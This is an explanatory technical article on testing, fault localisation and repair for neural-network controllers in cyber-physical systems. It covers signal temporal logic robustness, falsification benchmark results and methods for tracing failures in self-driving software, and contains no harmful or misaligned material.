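# Fault localisation and repair in AI-enabled cyber-physical systems

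## Learned controllers and their safety requirements

An AI-enabled cyber-physical system consists of a physical process and the computer that controls it, where at least one controlling part is a trained neural network. The physical process, which engineers call the plant, may be a car, an engine or a water tank. The network, or learned controller, repeatedly reads the state of the plant and outputs a control decision, such as how hard to accelerate.

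When such a system breaks a safety requirement, engineers need to find the part whose defect causes the failures (fault localisation) and change the system so that failing runs pass, without making passing runs fail (repair). Both tasks are likely to remain necessary. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) argues that the opacity of neural components rules out complete verification before deployment, so some unexpected failures are inevitable.

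### The control loop

At each time step, a learned controller reads the state of the plant and any outside signals, then computes one decision. The plant responds by moving to a new state, which the controller reads at the next step.

*Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop for adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a set speed while keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. The car with the controller is the plant. The car ahead is part of the environment, and its speed and position are external inputs. The controller combines these with its own car's speed and position and outputs an acceleration. This changes the car's speed and the gap between the cars, so each decision affects the inputs to all later ones. A run is one execution of this loop, from a starting state to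 a fixed end time.

Researchers who try to prove such systems safe use a standard cruise-control benchmark. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a network that receives five numbers: the set speed (30 metres per second), the desired time gap (1.4 seconds), the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference between the two cars' speeds. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) runs the same benchmark with the network making a decision every 0.1 seconds.

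Many cars also contain perception networks, such as one that finds other vehicles in a camera image. Lyu and colleagues leave these out because developers can test and debug them in isolation. A network that makes control decisions is harder to separate from its surroundings.

### Neurons, weights and biases

A neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight for that input, and adds up the products. It then adds one further number, the bias, and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function called the activation function. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous layer as its inputs. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SpectAcle*, write a whole layer in one line:

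*o*ᵢ = σ(*W*ᵢ *o*ᵢ₋₁ + *b*ᵢ)

Here *o*ᵢ₋₁ is the list of outputs from the previous layer, *W*ᵢ is the table of weights, *b*ᵢ is the list of biases and σ is the activation function. After the last hidden layer, the controller takes one more weighted sum, which is the control decision.

These networks are tiny by the standards of modern AI. The smaller of the two cruise-control networks in *SpectAcle* has three hidden layers of 10 neurons, with 200 weights between them. The larger has three hidden layers of 15 neurons, with 450 weights between them.

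For cruise control, Lyu and colleagues started with a conventional controller and set the thresholds in the safety requirement so that this controller always met it on the training inputs. They ran the controller on 10,000 randomly generated input signals and recorded the states it met and the decisions it made. They then trained the network's weights to reproduce those decisions with as little error as possible. The training objective measures how closely the network matches each decision and has no term for the distance to the car ahead, so a low training error does not by itself show that the car will keep a safe distance.

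### Stating a requirement precisely

To check a run automatically, engineers need the requirement in a form that a computer can evaluate. They usually write it in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced STL in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*. Their later overview, *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, describes an early use of STL to check simulated memory chips.

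An STL formula is built from simple comparisons such as "gap ≥ 10", joined with "and", "or" and "not". Temporal operators specify when the comparisons must hold. "Always[0,50]" means at every moment from 0 to 50 seconds, and "Eventually[0,5]" means at some moment within the next 5 seconds. Operators can also be nested. One cruise-control requirement in *SpectAcle* uses an "eventually" inside an "always" to require, in effect, that whenever the gap falls below a warning distance during the first 45 seconds, the car gets back to that distance within 5 seconds.

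A yes-or-no verdict discards useful information, since a car that stops 9.9 metres short of an obstacle and one that hits it both break a 10-metre rule. STL therefore has a second reading, which gives each run a robustness value. A positive value means that the run satisfies the requirement and a negative value means that it violates it, while the size says by how much. Several versions exist. Koll, Rosulek and Abbas (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic*, call the one built from maxima and minima the most common in testing and monitoring. Its main rules are short:

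- The robustness of "gap ≥ 10" at a given moment is the gap minus 10.
- The robustness of "A and B" is the minimum of the robustness of A and the robustness of B.
- The robustness of "always A" is the minimum of the robustness of A over the stated time interval.
- The robustness of "eventually A" is the maximum of the robustness of A over the stated time interval.

A value of exactly 0 is inconclusive under this scheme. Because the scheme takes the minimum, the value also does not depend on duration, so a car that drops to 8 metres for an instant gets the same value as one that stays at 8 metres for a minute. When "and" joins a distance to a speed, the rule compares metres with metres per second, so the choice of units can determine which half of the requirement sets the value.

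### A cruise-control run that fails

Take a car with a learned cruise controller and the requirement that the gap to the car ahead is always at least 10 metres:

always[0,*T*] (gap ≥ 10)

where *T* is the length of the run. At time 0 the gap is 30 metres, and it closes at 10 metres per second. The controller starts braking at 1.2 seconds, when the gap is 18 metres. Braking cuts the closing speed by 5 metres per second each second, so the closing speed reaches zero 2 seconds later. In those 2 seconds the car uses up another 10 metres.

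| Time (s) | Closing speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Gap minus 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| 2.0 | 6 | 11.6 | 1.6 |
| 2.4 | 4 | 9.6 | −0.4 |
| 3.2 | 0 | 8 | −2 |

The gap reaches its minimum of 8 metres at 3.2 seconds. The robustness value of the run is −2, the minimum of the last column. The violation onset is at about 2.3 seconds, when the gap first drops below 10 metres, more than a second after the controller began to brake.

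If the controller had started braking at 0.8 seconds, at the same rate, the smallest gap would have been 12 metres and the robustness value would have been +2. Starting at 1.0 seconds gives a smallest gap of exactly 10 metres and a robustness value of 0.

When "and" joins two parts of a requirement, the robustness of the whole is the smaller of the two parts' values. Suppose the car must also never exceed 30 metres per second, and its top speed in this run is 27. The speed part has a robustness of 3 and the gap part has −2, so the whole requirement has a robustness of −2.

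Both papers by Lyu and colleagues simplify the requirement to a fixed 10 metres for illustration. The benchmark actually requires a gap of at least 10 metres plus 1.4 times the car's own speed. At 20 metres per second the minimum is 38 metres, and the run above would have broken the rule from the start.

### Failures and faults

The run above contains a failure because the system broke its requirement. The cause of a failure is usually called a fault. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. An error is a wrong internal state that may or may not lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Somebody therefore has to judge what the fault is, and they may place it outside the machine, since the paper also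 counts it as a failure when a system does what its specification asks but the specification is inadequate. Different standards give these words different meanings, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out.

The judgement is often easy in hand-written software. Suppose the cruise controller were a program with the line "brake when the gap falls below 18 metres". At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the car needs 10 metres to stop closing, so the threshold should have been at least 20 metres. An engineer can point to the number 18 and explain what it was for and why it is wrong.

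A trained network's braking point depends on hundreds of weights acting together rather than on a single line of code, and nobody specified what any of those weights should be. A wrong output also does not prove a defect. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) notes that a classifier can mislabel an image without containing a bug, because statistical models do not guarantee perfect accuracy.

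Researchers have addressed this difficulty by defining faults in different ways. *TopoMap* (2025) ties a fault to a human mistake during development or training, a definition it takes from earlier work on bug reports and developer interviews. Lyu and colleagues call a neuron faulty if it is tuned badly enough to make the whole system fail, whether or not anyone made a mistake. Their definition suits repair better because it identifies something an engineer can change, but it does not guarantee a single answer. In the example, the controller could have avoided the failure by braking 0.2 seconds earlier, or by starting at 1.2 seconds and braking a quarter harder, at 6.25 metres per second squared. Different changes to the weights could produce either behaviour, and each would point to a different set of "faulty" weights.

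Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, measured how much this ambiguity matters in a related problem. They tested four tools that look for mistakes in how a network's training is set up, such as a badly chosen learning rate or activation function. When only one known fix per network counted as correct, the best tool found 31% of the faults on average. The researchers then searched for other changes that improved the network at least as much, retraining each candidate ten times because training is partly random. When they also counted those alternatives as correct, the best average rose to 61%. These percentages do not carry over to controllers, because the faults lay in the training set-up and not in individual weights. The same difficulty still applies to controllers, since a method can identify a useful place to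 make a change and still miss the one that the experimenters had in mind.

In many experiments on controllers, researchers alter some weights in a working network and check whether a method finds them. They know which weights are faulty because they introduced the fault themselves. When a controller fails because of poor training, they have no known set of faulty weights to check the method's results against.

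### Why classifier debugging does not carry over

Methods for finding faulty neurons and weights already existed for image classifiers. DeepFault, for example, compares how often each neuron is active when the classifier is right and when it is wrong, and uses the comparison to rank the neurons. Methods for controllers use the same idea, under the name of execution spectra. But DeepFault evaluates the network's outputs one at a time, needs a known correct answer for each input, and analyses the network in isolation. Lyu and colleagues identify three obstacles to using such methods on a learned controller.

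Unlike a picture of a cat, a single decision by a learned controller has no correct label. The merit of an acceleration command at 0.5 seconds, for example, depends on what the car does afterwards. Where a conventional controller served as the teacher, its output is a poor substitute for a label, because a network that brakes earlier than its teacher would count as wrong even though it may be safer. Engineers instead use the STL requirement to judge the run as a whole, and must work backwards from that verdict to assess individual decisions.

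**A failure comes from a sequence of decisions.** The controller in the example decided not to brake twelve times, once every 0.1 seconds from 0 to 1.1 seconds. Each decision reduced the gap by 1 metre. Ten of them would have been safe, because the car had a 30-metre gap, needed 10 metres to brake and had to keep a gap of at least 10 metres. Switching any two of the twelve to braking would have prevented the failure, so no particular two were the wrong ones. A method that examines one output at a time would therefore find no faulty decision here.

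**A learned controller can only be judged inside the whole system.** Unlike an image classifier's output, its output affects its next input. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) describes how a network trained on recorded data, once placed in the loop, acts in ways that make the mix of states it encounters differ from the mix in its training data.

Tests outside the loop can be misleading, as shown by work on driving planners, which are larger networks that output a path for the car to follow. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) updated a planner called PlanTF on new driving logs in 12 separate runs. They first compared the planned paths with those of recorded human drivers, without letting the planner drive, and the updated planner beat the original in 6 of the 12 runs. When the planner drove in simulation, it scored worse than the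 original in all 12. The offline measure ranked the updated planners in a similar order to the simulation, but it was unreliable for judging whether the new version was better than the old, which is the most important question after a repair.

How well offline results predict driving performance depends on the measure used. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for different driving systems and found no significant link between path error and driving score in simulation. A score based on whether the planned path avoids collisions, stays on the road and makes progress was a much better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings). However, this correlation is based on only eight systems, and some of them ranked differently in simulation. Wang and colleagues suggest that small deviations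 build up as the car drives on, which a check of one short path cannot capture.

Testing a small controller directly is fast enough to be practical. In *SpectAcle*, 100 simulated runs took about five minutes on average. Each run either passes or fails, and debugging has to start from those results.

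## What a failed test shows and what it leaves unknown

Debugging starts from failing runs, but a reasonably good controller may fail only rarely. Engineers therefore use falsification, a search for inputs that make the system violate its requirement. Falsification cannot prove a system safe, because it tests only some of the possible inputs.

### Searching for a failing run

The car ahead could change its acceleration at any moment, so it could behave in infinitely many ways. Falsification tools make the search manageable by describing each input signal with a few numbers. They usually use a piecewise-constant signal, which keeps one value for a stretch of time and then jumps to the next. For cruise control, Lyu and colleagues use ten stretches, with accelerations between −1 and 1. In a 50-second run with equal stretches, each value lasts five seconds, and a test is a list of ten numbers.

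The search then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a list of numbers and turn it into an input signal.
2. Simulate the whole system, with the controller in the loop.
3. Compute the robustness value of the run.
4. Stop if the value is negative. Otherwise use the values seen so far to pick the next list.

The robustness value guides the search towards a violation. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Pressing the throttle fully at the start and releasing it later gives a top speed of 119.6 in that period and a robustness of about 0.4. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2 and a robustness of about −0.2, which is a violation. A yes-or-no verdict would not distinguish the first run, which nearly broke the limit, from one in which the car never moved.

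The minima and maxima in the robustness rules make this value hard to optimise, because a small change in the input can shift the moment that sets the value and abruptly change the slope. Most tools therefore treat the simulator as a black box. Some train a faster approximation of it so they can run fewer simulations. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), for instance, uses a decision tree to guide the search.

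A search guided only by low robustness can keep returning to the same region of the input space. FalsifAI, which Zhang and colleagues built for systems with neural controllers, also measures coverage, meaning how much of the network's behaviour the tests have exercised. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) explains that the tool keeps a queue of promising inputs and searches around each one for lower robustness. When a new input increases coverage, the tool adds it to the queue even if it has not caused a failure.

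How the inputs are encoded also limits what these tools can find. Because each input is divided into ten five-second stretches, no test includes a car ahead that brakes for one second and then speeds up again. The tests also include no emergency stops, because accelerations are limited to between −1 and 1.

### Results on learned controllers

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition, provides the best public comparison of tools that test and verify cyber-physical systems. Each tool gets ten attempts at each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, 2026). Two of the benchmarks have a learned controller.

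One of these controllers holds a levitating magnet at a reference position. Whenever the magnet is off by more than a tolerance of 0.005 plus 3% of the reference, it must return to within tolerance in at most two seconds and then stay there for one second. A variant widens the 3% to 4%, which makes violations rarer. The table gives the number of successful attempts out of ten and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in those attempts. All tools had to use a reference signal with exactly three constant values.

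| Tool | How it chooses inputs | 3% tolerance | 4% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Uniformly at random | 10 (277) | 4 (358) |
| ARIsTEO | Searches a fast approximate model | 10 (129) | 1 (305) |
| ATheNA | Robustness plus hand-written hints | 10 (53) | no result |
| ForeSee | Targets selected parts of the formula | 10 (127) | 5 (809) |
| GLLMPro | A language model proposes inputs | 10 (158) | 10 (170) |
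| Ψ-TaLiRo | Bayesian optimisation | 10 (76) | 0 |

The organisers' checking software did not confirm the ARIsTEO and ATheNA results on this benchmark. Even without those results, guided search clearly beat random sampling at the 3% tolerance. At 4%, only GLLMPro succeeded every time, and Ψ-TaLiRo did worse than random sampling.

The ranking also depends on the input format. When each tool could use its own format, random sampling needed 39 simulations on average at the 3% tolerance. ForeSee needed 73, ATheNA 198 and Ψ-TaLiRo 367, so guidance did not reduce the number of simulations here.

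The other learned controller must keep the pressure in a steam condenser between 87 and 87.5 from 30 to 35 seconds. No tool that reported a result in 2026 found a violation, but that does not mean there are none. In 2025, a tool called FReaK found one in each of ten attempts, after 45 simulations on average, according to the comparison by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues. FReaK, which did not enter in 2026, fits a simpler model to the system and computes which states that model can reach.

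The condenser also shows that a failed search can be weak evidence that no violation exists. One entrant, Part-X, estimates what share of the possible inputs cause a violation. Under competition rules that left the input format open, its 95% confidence bounds for the condenser were both zero. FReaK had found violations under the same rules, although the two tools may have coded their inputs differently.

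Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built a falsifier around GPT-5 mini, a small, older language model. It beat or tied the best 2025 entrants on 14 of 21 requirements, often because the input names suggested what to do, such as pressing the throttle to make a car go too fast. It succeeded in only one attempt in ten on the magnet with the 3% tolerance, and in none on the condenser. They had capped it at 100 simulations to save money, but that does little to explain the magnet result, since random sampling usually needs fewer simulations there. More likely, the signal names offer few clues about where a trained network goes wrong. GLLMPro's success suggests that this limit is not inherent to language models.

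*FAICYS*, Gaaloul's plan for a project funded by the US National Science Foundation, argues that many existing techniques work less well on AI-enabled systems than on traditional ones. The condenser results fit that view and the magnet results mostly do not, but two benchmarks are too few to settle the question.

### Why diagnosis also needs passing runs

A falsification tool can stop at the first failure, but one failing run is not enough for diagnosis because almost every part of the controller was active during it. Even a weight that strongly influences the output in every failing run may have just as much influence in every passing run. Only comparing failing runs with passing runs can separate weights that matter for the failure from weights that always matter.

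Lyu and colleagues design their experiments so that passing and failing runs can be compared. They generate 100 random tests for each system, then alter weights in a working controller and keep the altered version only if it passes between 10% and 90% of the tests. Every faulty controller in their study therefore has at least ten failing and ten passing runs.

Random testing may find few failures in a real controller. With the fixed input format, random sampling needed 277 simulations on average to make the magnet controller fail, so roughly one random input in 277 causes a failure. A suite of 100 random tests would have about a 30% chance of containing at least one failure. When a controller fails this rarely, engineers have to add failures found by falsification to the suite.

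The failures added by a search tend to be similar, which can mislead a comparison of failing and passing runs. If the car ahead brakes hard in every failing run and drives steadily in every passing run, the comparison may pick out the weights that respond to hard braking, whether or not they are faulty. It helps to include near misses from the same search, which are passing runs with inputs close to those of the failing runs. Fewer differences between the two groups then come from the inputs.

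The tests must also be repeatable. If a test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same input, a different result after a repair may have nothing to do with the repair. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, point out that factors outside an engineer's control can change the outcome of a real-world driving scenario. A simulator with fixed settings avoids much of this variation, and engineers can run each test several times if any randomness remains.

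Even a stored input is easy to get wrong. Khandait and colleagues re-ran the inputs that competitors submitted, and some of the claimed failures could not be confirmed. One tool, FalCAuN, checks signals only at separate points in time and misses what happens between them. In another case, a tool exported a throttle angle just under the 61.2-degree limit as exactly 61.2, which made the input invalid.

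Finally, a safety rate applies only to the test suite that produced it. Lyu and colleagues sample accelerations uniformly, but real drivers' accelerations are not uniformly distributed. A safety rate of 90% is useful for comparing two controllers on the same tests, but it does not estimate how often either would fail in use.

### Finding the violation onset

After a run fails, the next step is to find when it went wrong. Lyu and colleagues use trace diagnostics, a technique by Bartocci and colleagues that works back from the violated formula to the moments that made it false. For "always (gap ≥ 10)", these are all the moments when the gap is below 10 metres.

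In the cruise-control run from the previous section, braking begins at 1.2 seconds with a gap of 18 metres. After *s* seconds of braking, the gap is

18 − 10*s* + 2.5*s*²

The gap first reaches 10 metres when *s* is about 1.1, so the violation onset is at about 2.3 seconds. If the car keeps braking at the same rate, the gap is back to 10 metres at about 4.1 seconds. Trace diagnostics would return the whole interval from the onset to 4.1 seconds.

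The gap first falls below 10 metres at 2.3 seconds, which is the onset of the failure. It is smallest at 3.2 seconds, and that smallest gap determines the robustness value. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues call 3.2 seconds the critical time and pass it to their language model, because a smaller gap at that moment would lower the robustness further. The onset is more useful for diagnosis, because nothing the controller did after 2.3 seconds can have caused the initial drop below 10 metres.

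With one decision every 0.1 seconds, that still leaves 24 decisions, 12 not to brake and 12 to brake. The onset shows where to stop looking, but not which of the 24 decisions mattered.

### Missed deadlines and causation monitoring

The onset is harder to place when a requirement allows the car time to recover. An example is the 5-second recovery requirement for cruise control, with the warning distance simplified to a fixed 12 metres. Suppose the gap falls below that distance at 20 seconds and stays below it until 30 seconds.

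The onset is at 25 seconds, when the deadline expires and nothing the car does later can make the run pass. The lapse starts at 20 seconds, but the requirement allows short lapses, so the run could still pass at that point. An analysis that stopped at 20 seconds would ignore the five seconds in which the controller should have ended the lapse and did not.

The onset alone still hides when the trouble began and when it ended. Zhang, An and colleagues (2023), in *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, recover both. They collect what they call the violation epoch, the set of all moments at which a comparison in the formula contributes to the violation. In their own example, a car whose speed rises above 10 must start to slow down within 5 time units, and the times are the same as here. Applied to the gap, their rules give two intervals:

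- From 20 to 25 seconds, the low gap starts deadlines that the controller goes on to miss.
- From 20 to 30 seconds, the gap is not back to 12 metres, which is why it misses them.

Zhang and colleagues compute this while the system runs, which ordinary monitors do less well. An ordinary monitor tracks the best robustness value the run could still achieve, which can never rise. For example, suppose a car with a speed limit of 10 breaks it at 20 seconds, is 5 over at 30, drops back under at 35 and breaks it again from 40 to 45. The monitor reaches −5 at 30 seconds and stays there, so it shows neither the recovery nor the second violation.

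A causation monitor instead checks whether the current moment adds to the violation epoch, so it can report both violations separately. A second version measures how close the current moment is to adding to the epoch. In the slow-down example, the value is −3 at 30 seconds and 5 at 35 seconds, after the car has begun to slow. The lowest value so far equals the ordinary monitor's output, so engineers lose no information by switching. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, neither version took significantly longer to run than existing monitors.

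The main gain for diagnosis is that a run with two violations counts as two failures, which may have different causes. The same information can also help find failures. CRLFal, a 2026 ARCH-COMP entrant, uses it to reward a learning algorithm at every step of a run. On the requirement that a car stay below 120 for 20 seconds, CRLFal found a violation in all ten attempts, after 31 simulations on average, while random sampling found none. CRLFal has no competition results on the two learned controllers.

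"Causation" has a narrow meaning here. The violation epoch contains the moments at which the gap broke the formula, but not the control decisions that made the gap that small, which may have come well before it.

### Diagnose, or just retrain?

A failed test provides an input, a verdict and, with trace diagnostics, the time of the failure, but none of these identifies the cause. The 10-metre failure could come from a network that brakes too late or too gently, a distance sensor that reads too high, or worn brakes, and the test result would be the same in each case.

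A single failure may have several correct explanations. In *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026) study simulated cars that a neural network steers around obstacles. After a crash, they look for a set of obstacles that reproduces it without the others, but no longer does so if any obstacle in the set is removed. One crash can have more than one such set. For example, obstacles 1 and 4 might be enough, and so might obstacles 2 and 4. An engineer who finds only the first set and teaches the car to handle it may leave the second problem in place. Because Yaacov and colleagues treat the network as a black box, these explanations concern the scene and do not show what to change inside the network.

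A repair needs that information, or at least benefits from it. Even in a small cruise-control network, searching 20 suspicious weights is a far smaller task than searching every weight. Lyu and colleagues give this reason for going beyond falsification, which they say mostly shows that unsafe behaviour exists. Researchers have been slow to do so. Shaw and colleagues found that surveys of testing for autonomous driving contain little about what happens after a failure.

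An engineer could reasonably skip all of this and instead add the failing runs to the training data, retrain the network and test it again. Controllers this small take little compute to train and test. Retraining also does not depend on the fault being confined to a few weights, which it may not be if the controller is badly trained. A list of suspect weights may not help, either. Shaw and colleagues cite a study by Parnin and Orso in which tools that ranked suspicious code did not always make repair faster. But that study concerned human programmers and ordinary software, and a search algorithm may make better use of a ranking.

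Retraining requires better decisions for the failing runs. A conventional controller that served as the teacher can supply them if it handles those runs safely. If it also fails, or if there was no teacher, the failing runs show only that something should have been different. Retraining can also disturb behaviour that was fine before. The updated planners in *ContinualDrive* illustrate this risk, although they were updated on ordinary driving logs rather than corrected failures. Targeted repair can also cause new failures elsewhere if it fits the tests too closely.

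A fair experiment could do much to settle whether targeted repair works better than retraining. It would start with controllers that failed because of poor training, rather than ones with deliberately altered weights. Both approaches would get the same failing runs and the same amount of computation, including any used to obtain better decisions. The experiment would then compare safety rates and regressions on new tests, over several rounds of retraining. A third group, with repairs to randomly chosen weights, would show whether the diagnosis helped or whether any small adjustment would have worked as well. If retraining did as well as targeted repair, there would be little reason to look for individual faulty weights in networks of this size.

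An engineer would still have to find out whether the network is at fault before choosing between retraining and repair. If the distance sensor reads too high, for example, a network retrained in a simulator with a perfect sensor will keep braking too late on the road.

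## Finding the component at fault

The cruise-control car that comes within 8 metres of the car ahead may have a good network. Suppose the network starts braking at a gap of 21 metres, which should leave a smallest gap of 11. If the distance sensor reads 3 metres too high, braking starts at 18 metres and the gap shrinks to 8. If the sensor is accurate but worn brakes slow the car by 3.85 metres per second squared instead of 5, the gap shrinks by 13 metres instead of 10, again to 8. This problem would not show up in a simulator that overstates the strength of the brakes, so it would stay hidden until the car was on the road. The requirement of a 10-metre gap may also be wrong, if the car needs less.

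Shaw and colleagues count finding the faulty component among the biggest challenges in debugging self-driving cars. When a car fails to stop, for example, it may not have detected the vehicle ahead, or its control software may not have sent the signal to brake. Such causes look alike from outside, so engineers have to examine the signals that pass between components to tell them apart. A faulty sensor creates a gap between the measured and the true distance, while worn brakes create a gap between the deceleration the network commanded and the deceleration the car achieved.

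### How an early error spreads

A self-driving car usually has a chain of software modules. Perception finds objects in the sensor data, prediction forecasts how they will move, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. Each module works from the output of the one before, so an error in an early module can show up much later as a bad output from a different one.

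Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, trace how an error passed from one module to the next in the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. The victim was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car detected her 5.2 seconds before the collision but classified her as a stationary vehicle, and at 1.5 seconds it classified her as an unknown stationary obstacle. Each change of label cleared the record of her movement, so the prediction module forecast her path wrongly. The planning module then treated her as stationary and planned a path around her, which the control module followed correctly. The car recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the collision.

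An engineer who examined only the planned path would see a car steering badly around a pedestrian. But the path made sense given the forecast, which resulted from the lost record. The engineer also has a lot of data to read. In Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, the modules can exchange more than 100 messages a second, and one planning message can contain over a thousand numbers.

Few researchers have worked on finding the component at fault. Shaw and colleagues looked for papers on debugging self-driving cars published up to February 2025 and found 15, ten of which try to locate faults. They classified four of the ten as narrowing the fault to a module, three to a single message and four to the code, counting one paper twice. They defined code broadly, including the settings of a planner and the order in which driving rules apply. They concluded that no tool could yet automatically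 pinpoint the lines responsible for a failure. Ordinary debugging tools compare which code ran in passing and failing tests, but this helps less in a driving system because most modules run in every test.

Sometimes no component is at fault, because another road user caused the crash. *DiaVio* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model fine-tuned on real accident reports to diagnose violations found in simulation. It is meant to establish whether the driving system caused each violation and what kind it was. This can save engineers from searching the software for a fault that is not there, but it does not identify the faulty module when there is one.

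### Re-running the accident with one change

The most direct way to test a suspected cause is to remove it and see whether the accident still happens. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, do this in a simulator, in four steps:

1. Replay the accident from the recorded positions of the car and everything around it.
2. Search for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents the accident, such as moving or removing another vehicle. This identifies the trigger and gives a second, very similar run without an accident.
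3. Compare the messages between modules in the two runs, and find the module that departed from normal first.
4. Search that module's settings for the smallest change that prevents the accident in the original surroundings.

In the last step, the car must drive as it originally did until shortly before the accident. Otherwise, a setting that keeps the car parked would count as a solution.

The third step needs a measure of difference, because two runs with the same set-up never match exactly. ROCAS treats each message as a tree of fields. A single value scores 0 if it is the same in both runs and 1 if it differs, and a group of fields scores the average of its members. For example, if a planning message contains a lane number and a list of four path points, and only two of the points differ, the list scores 0.5 and the message 0.25. ROCAS uses the first few seconds of the two runs to measure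 how much difference is noise, then looks for a sudden jump above that level. It then works backwards from the control module, keeping a link between modules only if the earlier jump came at most three seconds before the later one. Of the modules still connected, it picks the one that jumped first.

In one accident, a car running the open-source system LAV stopped in a roundabout. LAV has a network that takes the camera image and outputs the probability that the car should brake, and the car brakes whenever this exceeds 0.1. A red truck ahead looked enough like a red light to raise the output to about 0.2. The car drove on when the truck was removed. With the truck still there, raising the threshold to 0.5 also let the car through, but raising the speed limit in the settings did not.

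Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types. For ten types, it found a setting responsible for the accident. The other two types, which cover 7 of the accidents, had no such setting. In one, other vehicles hit the stationary car from the side or behind, and in the other, the car had no feasible route. Narrowing the search to one module mattered a great deal, since a search through all 1,114 of Apollo's settings found nothing in 12 hours.

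The roundabout case also shows the main weakness of this approach. The network misread the truck, and ROCAS found a setting that made the misreading harmless. For another accident, in which the car obeyed the wrong traffic light, the tool raised the same threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. A car with that setting might also ignore real red lights when the network is only 80% sure. Feng and colleagues checked for new problems on 200 further cases, and every changed setting improved the success rate. But they made those cases by slightly altering the original runs, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary junctions. They describe the tool as a way to help tune settings, not to fix them.

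Wan and colleagues re-run the scenario with one module's output, rather than its settings, changed to an ideal version. They can work out the ideal output because the simulator has the true position of every object. If the violation disappears, the module's original output caused it. Their tool then narrows the cause to a single message. On a benchmark of real bugs, it found the right module and message every time. Across all its tests, including those with injected faults, it found the right message in over 98% of cases.

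The pedestrian crash suggests that such replacements can't always identify the faulty module on their own. Correct labels might well have prevented the crash, but so might a perfect forecast, because it would override any perception errors. If both replacements worked, an engineer would need to know the order of the modules to see that the error began in perception. An ideal output is also harder to define for planning, where many different paths can be safe. The tool assumes that one module caused the failure, which Shaw and colleagues list as a limitation.

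### Comparing a failing run with a nearby passing run

One of the steps in ROCAS is to compare the failing run with a near-identical passing run. *Search-based Testing for Accurate Fault Localization in CPS* (Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues, 2022) bases its whole method on that comparison. The method works with Simulink, a program in which engineers draw a system as blocks joined by signals.

Given a failing test and an STL requirement, the method searches for a passing test whose input is as close as possible to that of the failing test. It runs both tests on the same faulty model, records every internal signal, and finds the first moment the two runs differ. It marks the signals that differ most at that moment, and the blocks they come from, as suspects. If there are several failing tests, the method keeps the pair of runs that leaves the fewest suspects.

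One of their models is an automatic gearbox that must keep the car below 120 miles per hour and the engine below 4,500 revolutions per minute. They injected a fault that adds 10 units to the engine torque. The model then failed a test in which the throttle jumps from 10 to 68 after one second; the robustness value was −1.8. The search found that a jump to 65 passes, with a value of +0.8. When they compared the runs, only one signal stood out, and it came from the engine part of the model, where the fault was.

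But the throttle alone could explain that result. The two inputs differ from one second onwards, which is also when the suspect signal first differs. The fault adds the same 10 units in both runs, so it cancels out when the method subtracts one torque signal from the other. Engine torque responds directly to the throttle, so it might have stood out in a healthy model too. Running the same two tests on the healthy model would show how much of the suspicion comes from the fault.

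Bartocci and colleagues made 240 faulty versions of three models, with one to three faults in each. Their method correctly identified the faulty parts in all 240, taking about 25 seconds for each diagnosis. An older tool, CPSDebug, identified them correctly in 100. The new method's diagnoses vary in precision, though. In the gearbox model, engineers would have to inspect 9 of 77 blocks in an example with one fault, and 24 in an example with three.

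### HINT: from a recording to the code

Both of these approaches need a simulator that can reproduce the failure. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HINT, which diagnoses a single failed run without repeating it. HINT uses language-model agents to find the faulty module and then the faulty code. It needs a recording of the run, a description of the traffic scenario, the design documents and the source code.

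HINT first lines up the outputs of all modules in time. It uses STL to find the violation interval, which starts at the violation onset and lasts while the robustness value is below zero. It also draws the road and the paths of all vehicles from above, and a language model turns the drawing and the signals into a written description.

An agent then lists possible module errors, such as "prediction forecast the wrong path", and picks the most promising. Each type of hypothesis has a prepared check, with scripts that pull the relevant evidence from the recording. The check covers three points:

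- Do the module's inputs and recent observations explain its output?
- Does the output fit what the later modules went on to do?
- Does the output make sense given the map and the surrounding vehicles?

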